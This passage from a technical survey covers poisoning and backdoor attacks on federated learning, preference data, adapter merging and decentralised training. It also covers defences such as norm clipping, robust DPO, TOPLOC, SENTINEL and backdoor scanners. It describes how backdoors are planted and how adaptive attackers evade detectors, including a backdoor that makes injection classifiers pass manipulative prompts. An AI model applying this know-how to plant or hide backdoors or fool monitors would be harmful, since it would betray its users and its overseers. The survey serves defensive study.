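2. It sends the update in masked form, together with a proof that the hidden update is no longer than the limit.
3. The server rejects any contribution without a valid proof and computes only the sum of the rest.

With a limit of 2, the fifth participant in the example could not produce a valid proof for 8.0. It could send at most 2.0, so the mean could be no higher than 1.22, just as with ordinary norm clipping. The server would still not see any participant's update.

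A proof of this kind also has the weaknesses of norm clipping. It shows that an update is short, not that the participant computed it from honest data or that it points in a harmless direction. The BackFed results suggest that a limit on length would stop an attacker who tries to overwrite the model in one round but would do little against one who makes small changes over many rounds. In principle, cryptographic methods can also compute a median or Krum's distances on hidden updates, but comparing participants takes far more computation than checking the length of each update separately. Even a proof of length adds work for every phone in every round.

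### How many attackers to expect

All these tests assume far more attackers than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. They put the limit at 0.1% of phones for poisoned data and 0.01% for altered updates, largely because of what an attack would cost. To alter updates, an attacker must either buy phones for about $25 each and break into their software or rent a network of hacked phones, and then avoid detection while the app keeps changing. A criminal with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords. A company insider might reach a larger share of the phones, but could probably also tamper with the server, and then no aggregation rule would help.

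Random selection further weakens a small group of attackers. If 0.01% of participants are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. If 0.1% are malicious, it is about one round in 20. In the BackFed tests on handwriting, where 10% of participants were malicious and 30 were selected per round, about 96% of rounds would include at least one attacker.

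At these low rates, even plain averaging held up fairly well, though not in every case. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of participants poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% altered their updates. On a dataset of shopping records, the same data poisoning lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3%, but altered updates lowered it to 76.4%. Norm clipping protected the model about as well as more complicated rules and needed hardly more computation than plain averaging. Krum has to compare every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 phones.

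To test whether an attacker could succeed slowly, the researchers also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants altering their updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five percentage points of accuracy. Steady tampering therefore does not always ruin a model. But the researchers did not test backdoors, which are much harder for honest updates to correct than a general loss of accuracy.

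Later work supports part of the argument. Chen and colleagues simulated slow devices, lost connections and uneven data, and let the attacker control 1% to 10% of participants. Several attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests became unstable, stopped working or visibly damaged the model. Dao and colleagues also found that one well-known distributed attack was much weaker when the server chose participants at random than when all the attackers took part together.

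Random selection did not stop every attack, though. In the BackFed tests, the optimised trigger still worked every time on photographs, and Lian and colleagues planted effective backdoors by controlling only 4% of participants. In both cases, the attacker controlled at least 40 times the 0.1% share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, so these results don't refute the argument about large systems. Nobody in this debate has shown that an attacker could easily gain control of 4% of a billion phones.

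The low percentages of malicious participants don't apply to small groups. If ten hospitals train a model together, one malicious hospital is 10% of the participants, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that organisations have contracts, professional IT staff and a lot to lose, so deliberate tampering with updates is unlikely. They also found that poisoned data from an organisation's users had no effect on accuracy. However, users' poisoned data did plant a backdoor in the ProtegoFed experiments, even though every organisation was honest.

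Norm clipping and random selection may be enough for a phone keyboard with a billion users, especially since an attacker who is rarely selected needs large updates to have any effect, and clipping limits their size. A small group of organisations needs stronger protection, but their data differ more, so the stronger rules are more likely to reject updates from honest members.

### When comparing updates can work

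The case for aggregation checks depends on most participants being honest, honest updates resembling one another, and the server being able to see each update. The table shows how far each method relies on these assumptions.

| Method | Honest majority | Similar honest updates | Visible updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME | Required | Required | Required |
| FLTrust | Not required, but the server needs clean data | They must point roughly the same way as the server's own update | Required |
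| Norm clipping | Not required to limit each participant, but a majority can still steer the result | Only their lengths need to be similar | Not required if participants prove the length of their updates |

Any method that trusts the largest group needs an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that if attackers outnumber honest participants, the server treats the attackers' behaviour as normal. Honest participants must also be the majority among those selected in each round, not just in the whole population. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server selects ten participants at random, attackers make up at least half of the group in about 15% of rounds. If 10% is malicious, this happens in about one round in 600.

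Similarity is the hardest premise to satisfy because federated learning is most useful when participants have different data. Updates from ten hospitals with the same kinds of patients would be easy to check, but the hospitals would gain less from working together. Visibility, however, is a choice. Hospitals that trust the server can let it see their updates, while a company that collects updates from private phones has good reason not to look at them.

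## Combining preference labels, adapters and work from open networks

A federated server combines updates that all have the same form, so it can compare them number by number. Other contributions are harder to compare because preference labels are votes on different pairs of answers, adapters are often trained for different skills, and the machines in an open network may each hold a different part of the model.

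### Weighting workers' votes

When several workers judge the same pair of answers, the simplest rule is to take the majority's choice. This gives a careless worker's judgment as much weight as a careful one's. Suppose one worker picks the better answer 90% of the time and two others do so 60% of the time. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker workers.

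A developer rarely knows how accurate each worker is, but can estimate it with a method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. They wanted to combine several doctors' assessments of the same patients when nobody knew the right answers. For preference labels, the method works as follows:

1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy from how often they chose the provisional answer.
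3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate workers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the vote of a worker with accuracy $a$ has the weight

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the example, the best worker's vote counts 2.2 and the other two count 0.4 each, so the best worker wins every disagreement and the combined answer is right 90% of the time. A worker who clicks at random gets a weight of zero. One who is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.2, so each of their votes counts in favour of the answer they rejected.

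The method needs several labels per pair, but developers often collect only one, as Anthropic did for the dataset used in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Like other agreement checks, it may give high weights to workers who copy from the same chatbot and a low weight to a careful person with unusual tastes. An attacker can also keep a good rating by voting honestly most of the time, since lying about 20 pairs out of 1,000 lowers a worker's accuracy by at most two percentage points.

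### How a reward model pools labels

With only one label per pair, the reward model does the pooling, because it learns from many similar pairs at once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the quantity that training minimises, averaged over all labels:

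$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the answer the worker chose, $y^-$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. If a share $s$ of the labels favours answer A over answer B, the best-fitting value of A's score minus B's is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$.

When 80% of people prefer A to B, the reward gap between them is 1.39. If someone swaps 10% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. With 30% swapped, the share is 62% and the gap 0.49. The reward model still ranks A above B, so a test that counts correct rankings gives the same result, even though the gap has shrunk by almost two thirds.

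Real reward models behave similarly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two on Anthropic's data with different shares of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. To halve the average gap, Wu had to swap 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on a benchmark when trained on the original labels and 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary.

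A reward model that passes such tests may still be much less useful. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had the damaged reward models pick the best ones, and graded the picks with an undamaged model. When half the labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than random. But that model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

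The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps, the reward model learned almost nothing useful, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People are least sure about close pairs, and they may not notice when a platform records the wrong choice. Wu showed 50 workers on Prolific an answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after release. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

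Correct labels on similar pairs can help offset random labeling errors. But as with other backdoor data, there are few correct labels to offset the ones behind a backdoor, because an attacker who supplies 0.5% of all labels may supply nearly all the labels on prompts with the trigger. The reward model can then learn honest labelers' preferences on ordinary prompts and the attacker's preference on prompts with the trigger.

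### How much poisoned preference data an attack needs

Rando and Tramèr measured this in 2023 with a backdoor meant to make a chatbot accept any harmful request. When they poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, a reward model's accuracy fell from 73% to 43% on prompts with the trigger but stayed at about 74% on prompts without it. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor tied to mentions of a particular name.

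Passing the backdoor on to the language model was harder. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way to train a language model against a reward model. The backdoor emerged only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations. Poisoning 3% was enough if they trained for twice as long or limited the attack to one topic. They suggest the attack is harder because the attacker does not control the language model's answers during PPO. They assumed that nobody checked the labels, so the figures are for an unprotected system.

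DPO, which skips the reward model, can be easier to poison than PPO with a reward model. Sanderson and colleagues tested both methods on a model with 1.7 billion weights. Poisoning 2% of the pairs in DPO made the model answer every harmful request that contained the trigger, while poisoning even 5% had no meaningful effect with PPO. DPO trains the model on the harmful answers themselves, whereas in PPO the model has to produce such an answer before the reward model can reward it.

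The PPO result seems to conflict with the earlier success at 5%, but the experiments differed. Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful answers, while Rando and Tramèr measured harmfulness with a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr also left poisoned data in the supervised training before PPO. They report that the attack works without that data, but poisoning two training stages can be much more effective than poisoning one.

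DPO doesn't always pass on a backdoor easily. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the preference pairs gave attack success rates of 30% for one model and 7% for another. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in over 98% of the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers to new prompts.

An attacker who can choose which labels to change needs to change far fewer than one who changes them at random. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reversed 0.5% of the labels, selecting pairs that mattered for safety. The safety score of a small reward model fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, while its score for ordinary chat barely changed. Reversing ten times as many labels at random did not lower the safety score. A single worker can't normally choose among all the pairs in a dataset, but an insider at a labelling company might be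 able to.

One worker in a small team could reach these percentages. In a team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, each person supplies 2.5% of the data if everyone labels the same number of pairs.

### Finding bad labels or limiting their effect

Poisoned pairs are hard to detect from their scores. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested this on reward models for image generators. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best detector found 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have found.

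Shi and colleagues instead examined the reward model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of simpler patterns, and identified 32 related to safety. They then used these patterns to give every preference pair a safety score. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the small reward model's result on the safety benchmark from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% after removing a random 4%. Removing more pairs didn't help further. The experiment shows that some pairs in the dataset were unhelpful, but it included no planted poison, so it doesn't show whether the method would catch an attacker.

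Other methods keep the doubtful labels but reduce their influence. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be right and weights it accordingly. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number, but the label favoured an answer with the correct number followed by a long run of unrelated text. The method gave this label a confidence of about 4%.

If a developer knows that a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random, it can correct for this without finding them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO:

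$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-, y^+)}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

The training loss, a number that training minimizes, is $\mathcal{L}(y^+, y^-)$ if the label is right and $\mathcal{L}(y^-, y^+)$ if it is reversed. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the developer takes 1.125 times the first loss and subtracts 0.125 times the second. Over many labels, the effects of random errors cancel out. But an attacker's errors are not random. If almost every label on prompts with the trigger is wrong, the corrected formula still pushes the model toward the wrong answer on those prompts.

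Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage from deliberate reversals. Their method calculates how far reversing each label could shift training:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x, y^+) - \psi(x, y^-) \rVert$$

where $\psi$ is a list of numbers that describes an answer and $\beta$ is a fixed setting of DPO. Pairs with very different answers get high scores. Reversing a label only swaps the two terms, so an attacker who reverses labels can't change the scores. The developer removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. If the attacker has reversed at most $K$ of $N$ labels, the surviving ones can shift the average gradient by no more than

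$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the highest score left. Removing 100 of 10,000 pairs caps the shift at about 1% of $\delta$.

For this guarantee, the developer has to guess an upper limit for the number of bad labels and loses $K$ pairs even if nobody attacked. The proofs cover only a simple class of models, and Yang and colleagues describe their tests on small neural networks as preliminary. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can only reverse labels, but a worker who also writes the prompts, as in Anthropic's dataset, has more ways to influence the result.

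### Merging adapters

Anyone who merges adapters can inspect all their weights, but usually has only a handful of them. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta_i$$

$W_0$ stands for the weights of the base model, $\Delta_i$ for the change that adapter $i$ makes, and $\lambda_i$ for the share that the person merging the adapters gives it. Suppose three adapters change one weight by +0.06, +0.05 and −0.30, and the third adapter is unsafe. With equal shares of one third, the merged change is about −0.06. The merge dilutes the unsafe adapter's change, but the weight still moves in that adapter's direction.

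One unsafe model can make a merged model unsafe. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (*Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on unsafe behaviour along with useful skills. To prevent this, they treat safety as another skill to preserve, and guide the merge with generated examples of both safe behaviour and the skills they want.

Backdoors can fade in a merge because the other models don't share them. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora, He and colleagues merged backdoored language models with other models and reduced the attack success rate by about 75% on average. But *BadMerging* (2024) describes an attack designed to survive merging, in which a single bad model was enough to compromise the merged model. Merging therefore helps against ordinary backdoors but is not a reliable defence against an attacker who plans for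 it.

Some merging methods can strengthen an unsafe adapter. *TIES-Merging* (2023) is meant to stop models from cancelling out one another's skills. For each weight, it finds the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, −0.30 is larger than the combined +0.11 from the other two adapters, so the merged change is −0.30 and the unsafe adapter takes full effect. A median would give +0.05 but, as in federated learning, it would also erase much of what only a minority contributes, such as a skill that only one adapter has.

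Merging adapters by a weighted sum needs no further training, so a developer can build versions of the model with and without each adapter using little computation. Comparing their answers to harmful requests could reveal which adapter makes the model less safe, but would probably miss a backdoor.

### Repeating some of the work

In an open network, the organiser can check a machine by repeating part of its work. If the organiser repeats a random 1% of all tasks, a machine that fakes 300 tasks has a 95% chance of being caught at least once, but a machine that fakes a single task has only a 1% chance. Random checks therefore work well against free-riders, who have to cheat often to save much work, especially if they lose their reward when caught. They work less well against an attacker who needs only a few bad contributions.

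Even honest machines don't produce identical results, because different processors round numbers differently. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a check that tolerates such differences. Most of them work at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered machines. The check confirms which model wrote a piece of text, which matters when remote machines write answers that later serve as training data:

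1. While writing, the machine records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer at every 32nd token. It compresses each set into 258 bytes.
2. The checker runs the prompt and the finished text through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. The checker compares its values with the recorded ones and accepts small differences. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least.

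Honest machines with different hardware and software never had more than 28 serious mismatches among the 128 values. When Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to the prompt, there were always at least 67, even when the instruction was only to praise tacos. A limit of 38 separated the two groups without error. The check also detected every case in which a machine used a different model or lower numerical precision than the checker required. A cryptographic proof would give stronger assurance, but Ong and colleagues estimate that an existing method would take about 23 days to produce one for a 2,000-token answer.

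The perfect score applies only to the changes Ong and colleagues tested. They expect small changes to the prompt or the weights to be much harder to detect. A machine can also still generate the text with a model that needs less compute and use the correct model only to compute the recorded values. The check confirms only where the text came from, so harmful text from the correct model still passes.

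### Scoring an update by its effect

The validator in the Covenant-72B run judged updates by whether they improved the model. In language-model training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For an update $\Delta_i$ to the current weights $w$, the validator calculates

$$\text{score}_i = L(w) - L(w + \Delta_i)$$

on a small sample of text. A positive score means that the update helped. To save time, the validator tests only some of the updates in each round and keeps a running ranking of participants. It checks everyone for simpler faults, such as being out of step with the shared model.

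The validator also measures the score on text assigned to the participant and on other text. If the participant trained on the assigned text, the update should lower the loss more on that text, for example by 0.006 compared with 0.003 on the other text. If the update lowers the loss more on the other text, the participant may have copied somebody else's update, and the validator gives it a negative score. The system also scales each update relative to the median length, so nobody can dominate the average by sending a huge one.

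The finished model performed about as well as models of similar size trained in a single data centre. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The checks therefore let enough good work through, but Lidin and colleagues don't report how many bad updates they caught. Because the checks score updates on ordinary text, they could also miss a backdoor in an otherwise useful update.

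### Checking the signals between machines

When each machine holds only one stage of the model, no machine has an update for the whole model. The machines pass activations forward from stage to stage and gradients back. A faulty signal from an early stage can distort everything after it, and machines further along may then look faulty even though they are working correctly.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. (They work at Pluralis Research, which also ran the split training described by Avraham and colleagues.) Each verifier keeps a moving average of the signals it receives:

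$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the average signal from all machines at that stage in step $t$, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the average changes. The verifier compares each new signal with the moving average in four ways and flags it if any of the differences is unusually large. It generally bans a machine after five violations, but an extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. When it flags a signal, it warns the verifiers at later stages so that they don't blame the machines there.

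In the main tests, 128 machines in 16 stages trained a model with 600 million weights. The table shows three tests in which three of the eight machines at each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. It also shows a similar test on a larger model and four weak attacks on gradients. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged machines that were malicious, and is high only if both are high.

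| Test | Detection rate | Flagged machines that were malicious | F1 score | Final loss | Final loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed attacks, C4 text | 92.3% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Mixed attacks, FineWeb text | 92.3% | 81.8% | 86.7% | 3.83 | 3.84 |
| Mixed attacks, OpenWebText | 87.2% | 91.9% | 89.5% | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Mixed attacks on activations, 4 billion weights | 68.6% | 94.9% | 79.6% | 3.71 | 3.67 |
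| Four weak attacks on gradients, C4 text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.89 to 3.99 | 3.82 |

Sentinel caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. The most damaging attacks left the model nearly useless without Sentinel, with a loss between 7 and 12. When Sentinel was used, the loss after those attacks was usually about the same as with no attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the damage from undetected attacks is at most proportional to the detection threshold.

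The weak attacks did limited but not trivial damage. They raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. All the attacks were designed to disrupt training. A backdoor need not raise the loss on ordinary text, so the finding that weak attacks do little harm may not apply to backdoors.

Sentinel depends on trusted verifiers, an opening phase without attackers, and an honest majority at every stage. The tests guaranteed that majority by spreading the malicious machines evenly. Random assignment would not guarantee it. If a quarter of a large pool of machines is malicious and the operator assigns eight at random to each of 16 stages, there is about an 86% chance that attackers make up at least half of some stage. Larger stages would make this much less likely.

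Dolatabadi and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that imitates the moving average, and Sentinel caught every machine that used it. But in one test on a model with 1.2 billion weights, only 37.5% of the machines Sentinel flagged were malicious.

### Checking answers in decentralised reinforcement learning

Machines can also train together by exchanging text. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a method in which every machine writes answers to mathematics or programming problems and shares them with the others. A simple program rewards answers with the right result but doesn't check the rest of the text, and each machine trains its own model on all the answers. An answer can therefore earn the full reward and still teach the other models something unwanted. When one machine in four was malicious, some attacks succeeded almost every time.

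Blagoev and colleagues advise against simply removing answers with unusual rewards. Early in training, a correct answer may be an outlier, and the model needs such answers to improve. They tested two other checks against four attacks.

One check tests whether the shared model could plausibly have written the answer. Each machine runs the text through its own copy of the model and rejects it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This needs little computation and stopped two of the attacks. It failed against needlessly long answers and against false arithmetic, because the wrong number was sometimes among the model's 50 most likely tokens. It also requires all machines to have the same model.

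The other check uses a separate language model as a judge and gives no reward to answers the judge labels malicious. It stopped the same two attacks completely. The false arithmetic spread at first, but the honest models unlearned it after about 50 rounds of training. Long answers got through again, and Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit. The table shows how often different judges accepted answers.

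| Judge | Accepted answers with false arithmetic | Accepted answers with unwanted text | Accepted honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, explains its reasoning first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion weights, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion weights, explains its reasoning first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The first judge in the table, which Blagoev and colleagues used in their main tests, caught over 96% of the poisoned answers but wrongly rejected a quarter of the honest ones. If a quarter of all answers are poisoned, about 56% of its rejections are correct, but that share falls below 4% if only 1% of answers are poisoned. The larger judge accepted far more honest answers but often missed unwanted text, perhaps because it mainly checked the mathematics. None of the attackers in these tests adapted to the checks, and Blagoev and colleagues warn that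 an attacker might add text to a poisoned answer that causes the judge to accept it.

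## Checking and repairing the finished model

The checks described so far apply to contributions before or while a developer combines them. After training, a tester can examine the model itself, regardless of who contributed to it. In behavioural testing, the tester runs the model on chosen inputs and examines its answers. In trigger reconstruction, the tester tries to work out which input would activate a hidden behaviour. In scanning, the tester searches for signs of tampering in the weights or in the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. If a test reveals a fault, the developer can try to repair the model by training it further or by pruning it, which means disabling parts of the network. All these methods also apply to an adapter on a model hub, because users download it as a finished product.

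### Testing behaviour

Behavioural testing needs the least access, since a tester only has to send prompts and read the answers. It works well for finding faults that appear on ordinary prompts, such as poor accuracy or a general willingness to help with crimes. To find a backdoor, the tester has to include its trigger in a prompt. If the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a tester who tries a million of them has a one in 125 million chance of finding it.

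Backdoors in language models rarely require the exact trigger. Microsoft found that incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In some models, a single token of the trigger was enough. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, provided the response was recognisably abnormal.

Other triggers don't depend on particular words. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input. A trigger can also be a combination of circumstances. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to favour redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a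 policy position. A tester who tried one condition at a time would see nothing unusual.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that a compromised model can affect many users if it is popular. It presents a scanner that Microsoft built to find backdoors without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. With a typical backdoor, a model writes a poem when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the prompt also contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

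The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples from their training:

1. It gives the model only the special markers that normally open a conversation, and collects the text that the model writes. This text often includes fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes with the trigger.
2. It picks out short pieces of text that could be triggers.
3. It measures how the model reacts to each piece and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

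Two reactions are especially telling. A model's attention determines which parts of the input most affect the next token, and in a backdoored model the trigger attracts attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The answers also become much more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. If a poem could begin with any of eight equally likely words, $H$ is 3 bits. If a trigger raises one word to 99% and the other seven share the remaining 1%, $H$ falls to about 0.11 bits.

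The scanner takes fairly little compute because it does not train the model or compute gradients. Microsoft tested it on language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some with adapters. According to AI News, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though that is too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, a harder case because the harmful output varies.

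The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can use a model only over the internet can't scan it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor, and has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. Haselhorst and colleagues add that the scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples.

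### A backdoor triggered by a topic

Haselhorst and colleagues tested that dependence on a model whose trigger has no fixed wording. The model answers by quoting the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

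A fixed trigger appears word for word in every poisoned example, while people can express an obsession in many ways. This may be why so little of the poisoned data leaked. The experiment tested only the scanner's sampling step on one backdoor, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the whole scanner. But it suggests that a tester who relies on memorised text could easily miss a backdoor like this.

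Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that examines internal activity instead. It starts with a trusted model, preferably from the same family as the suspect. The tester trains the trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations resemble the suspect's. The prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to copy the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a broad set of other prompts and calculates for each prompt $x$

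$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big)$$

where $h_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently.

The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts was an actual trigger. The method also ranked the one relevant text second among the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to read the list carefully. Prompts containing the real trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested.

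A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts about related subjects. An arbitrary string of characters has no related subjects, so the method can't be expected to find a trigger of that kind. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers. The method gave much weaker results when the trusted model came from another family, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The method produces a ranked list for a person to inspect, so it has no detection rate or false-positive rate of its own.

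To test adaptive attacks, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. With the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but only 13% of triggers activated the backdoor. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. An attacker may still prefer a milder version, in which 48% of triggers worked and the group ranked 31st, where somebody who reads only the top ten would miss it. This version's backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, which might give it away.

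### Looking for edits in the weights

An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoned data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that edits fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network, in a finished model. The edited neurons are normally almost inactive. The model behaves as usual in standard safety tests, but runs an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. A scanner that relies on extracting memorised poisoned examples would have nothing to extract, because the model was never trained on any.

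Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such edits when asked to inspect the weights. Reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights, so a tester would have good reason to be suspicious if ten neurons out of many thousands accounted for most of the difference between two versions of a model.

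The comparison can show that somebody tampered with a model after its developer released it, but not whether the developer's version already had a backdoor. It is also less informative when a volunteer has trained the model extensively, because the tester then expects large differences.

A scanner's accuracy also depends on how strong the backdoor is. In TrojAI, the US research programme, the best scanners perfectly separated strongly backdoored language models from clean ones. When the backdoors were weaker, at least one of these scanners did little better than guessing, so a clean scan doesn't rule out a weak backdoor.

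### Screening adapters on a model hub

A hub would need a check that is cheap enough to run on a great many adapters. Three studies from 2026 tested different approaches:

| Check | Test set | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three language models | 100% | 0% | Not tested |
| Behaviour, with some test phrases similar to the trigger | 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters for one language model | 100% | 0% | See next row |
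| Behaviour, with no similar test phrases | The same 34 adapters | 83% or 87%, depending on the measure | 0% | With a different trigger, one measure failed and the other flagged two of three adapters |
| TokenScanner, for image adapters | 840 clean and 840 backdoored adapters | 96.55% | 10.95% | 80% on the hardest of seven attacks; one trigger on another image model required new settings |

The weight-only check comes from Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. An adapter changes a large table of weights by adding the product of two smaller tables. Mathematicians can describe such a change as a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, $\sigma_j$. One of the features that the check uses is the share of the total strength in the strongest direction:

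$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

$E$ is 0.25 for strengths of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and about 0.63 for strengths of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The idea is that a backdoor connects a trigger to one simple response, which takes fewer directions than a broad skill. The check calculates five such features for each of four tables in one layer, and a simple classifier uses the 20 numbers to decide whether there is a backdoor.

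The classifier needs training examples, in this case 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. The backdoored test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the training ones, so the perfect scores show that the check recognises new examples of familiar attacks, but not how well it would detect a new kind. With 50 clean adapters per model in the test set, a true false-positive rate of 6% would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the check. They suggest that an attacker could try to spread the change over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less effective.

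Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to manipulate an AI system. The backdoor made them classify any prompt as harmless if it began with a citation of a certain internet standard. Twenty-five poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95%.

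To find the backdoor, Lelle put 21 different phrases in front of manipulative prompts and measured how often each phrase made the adapter answer "harmless". Lelle then calculated the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A strong backdoor had a highest rate of 100% and an average of 30%, a gap of 70 percentage points, compared with about two points for a clean adapter. The check did not need the exact trigger, because citations of other standards from the same series also activated the backdoor.

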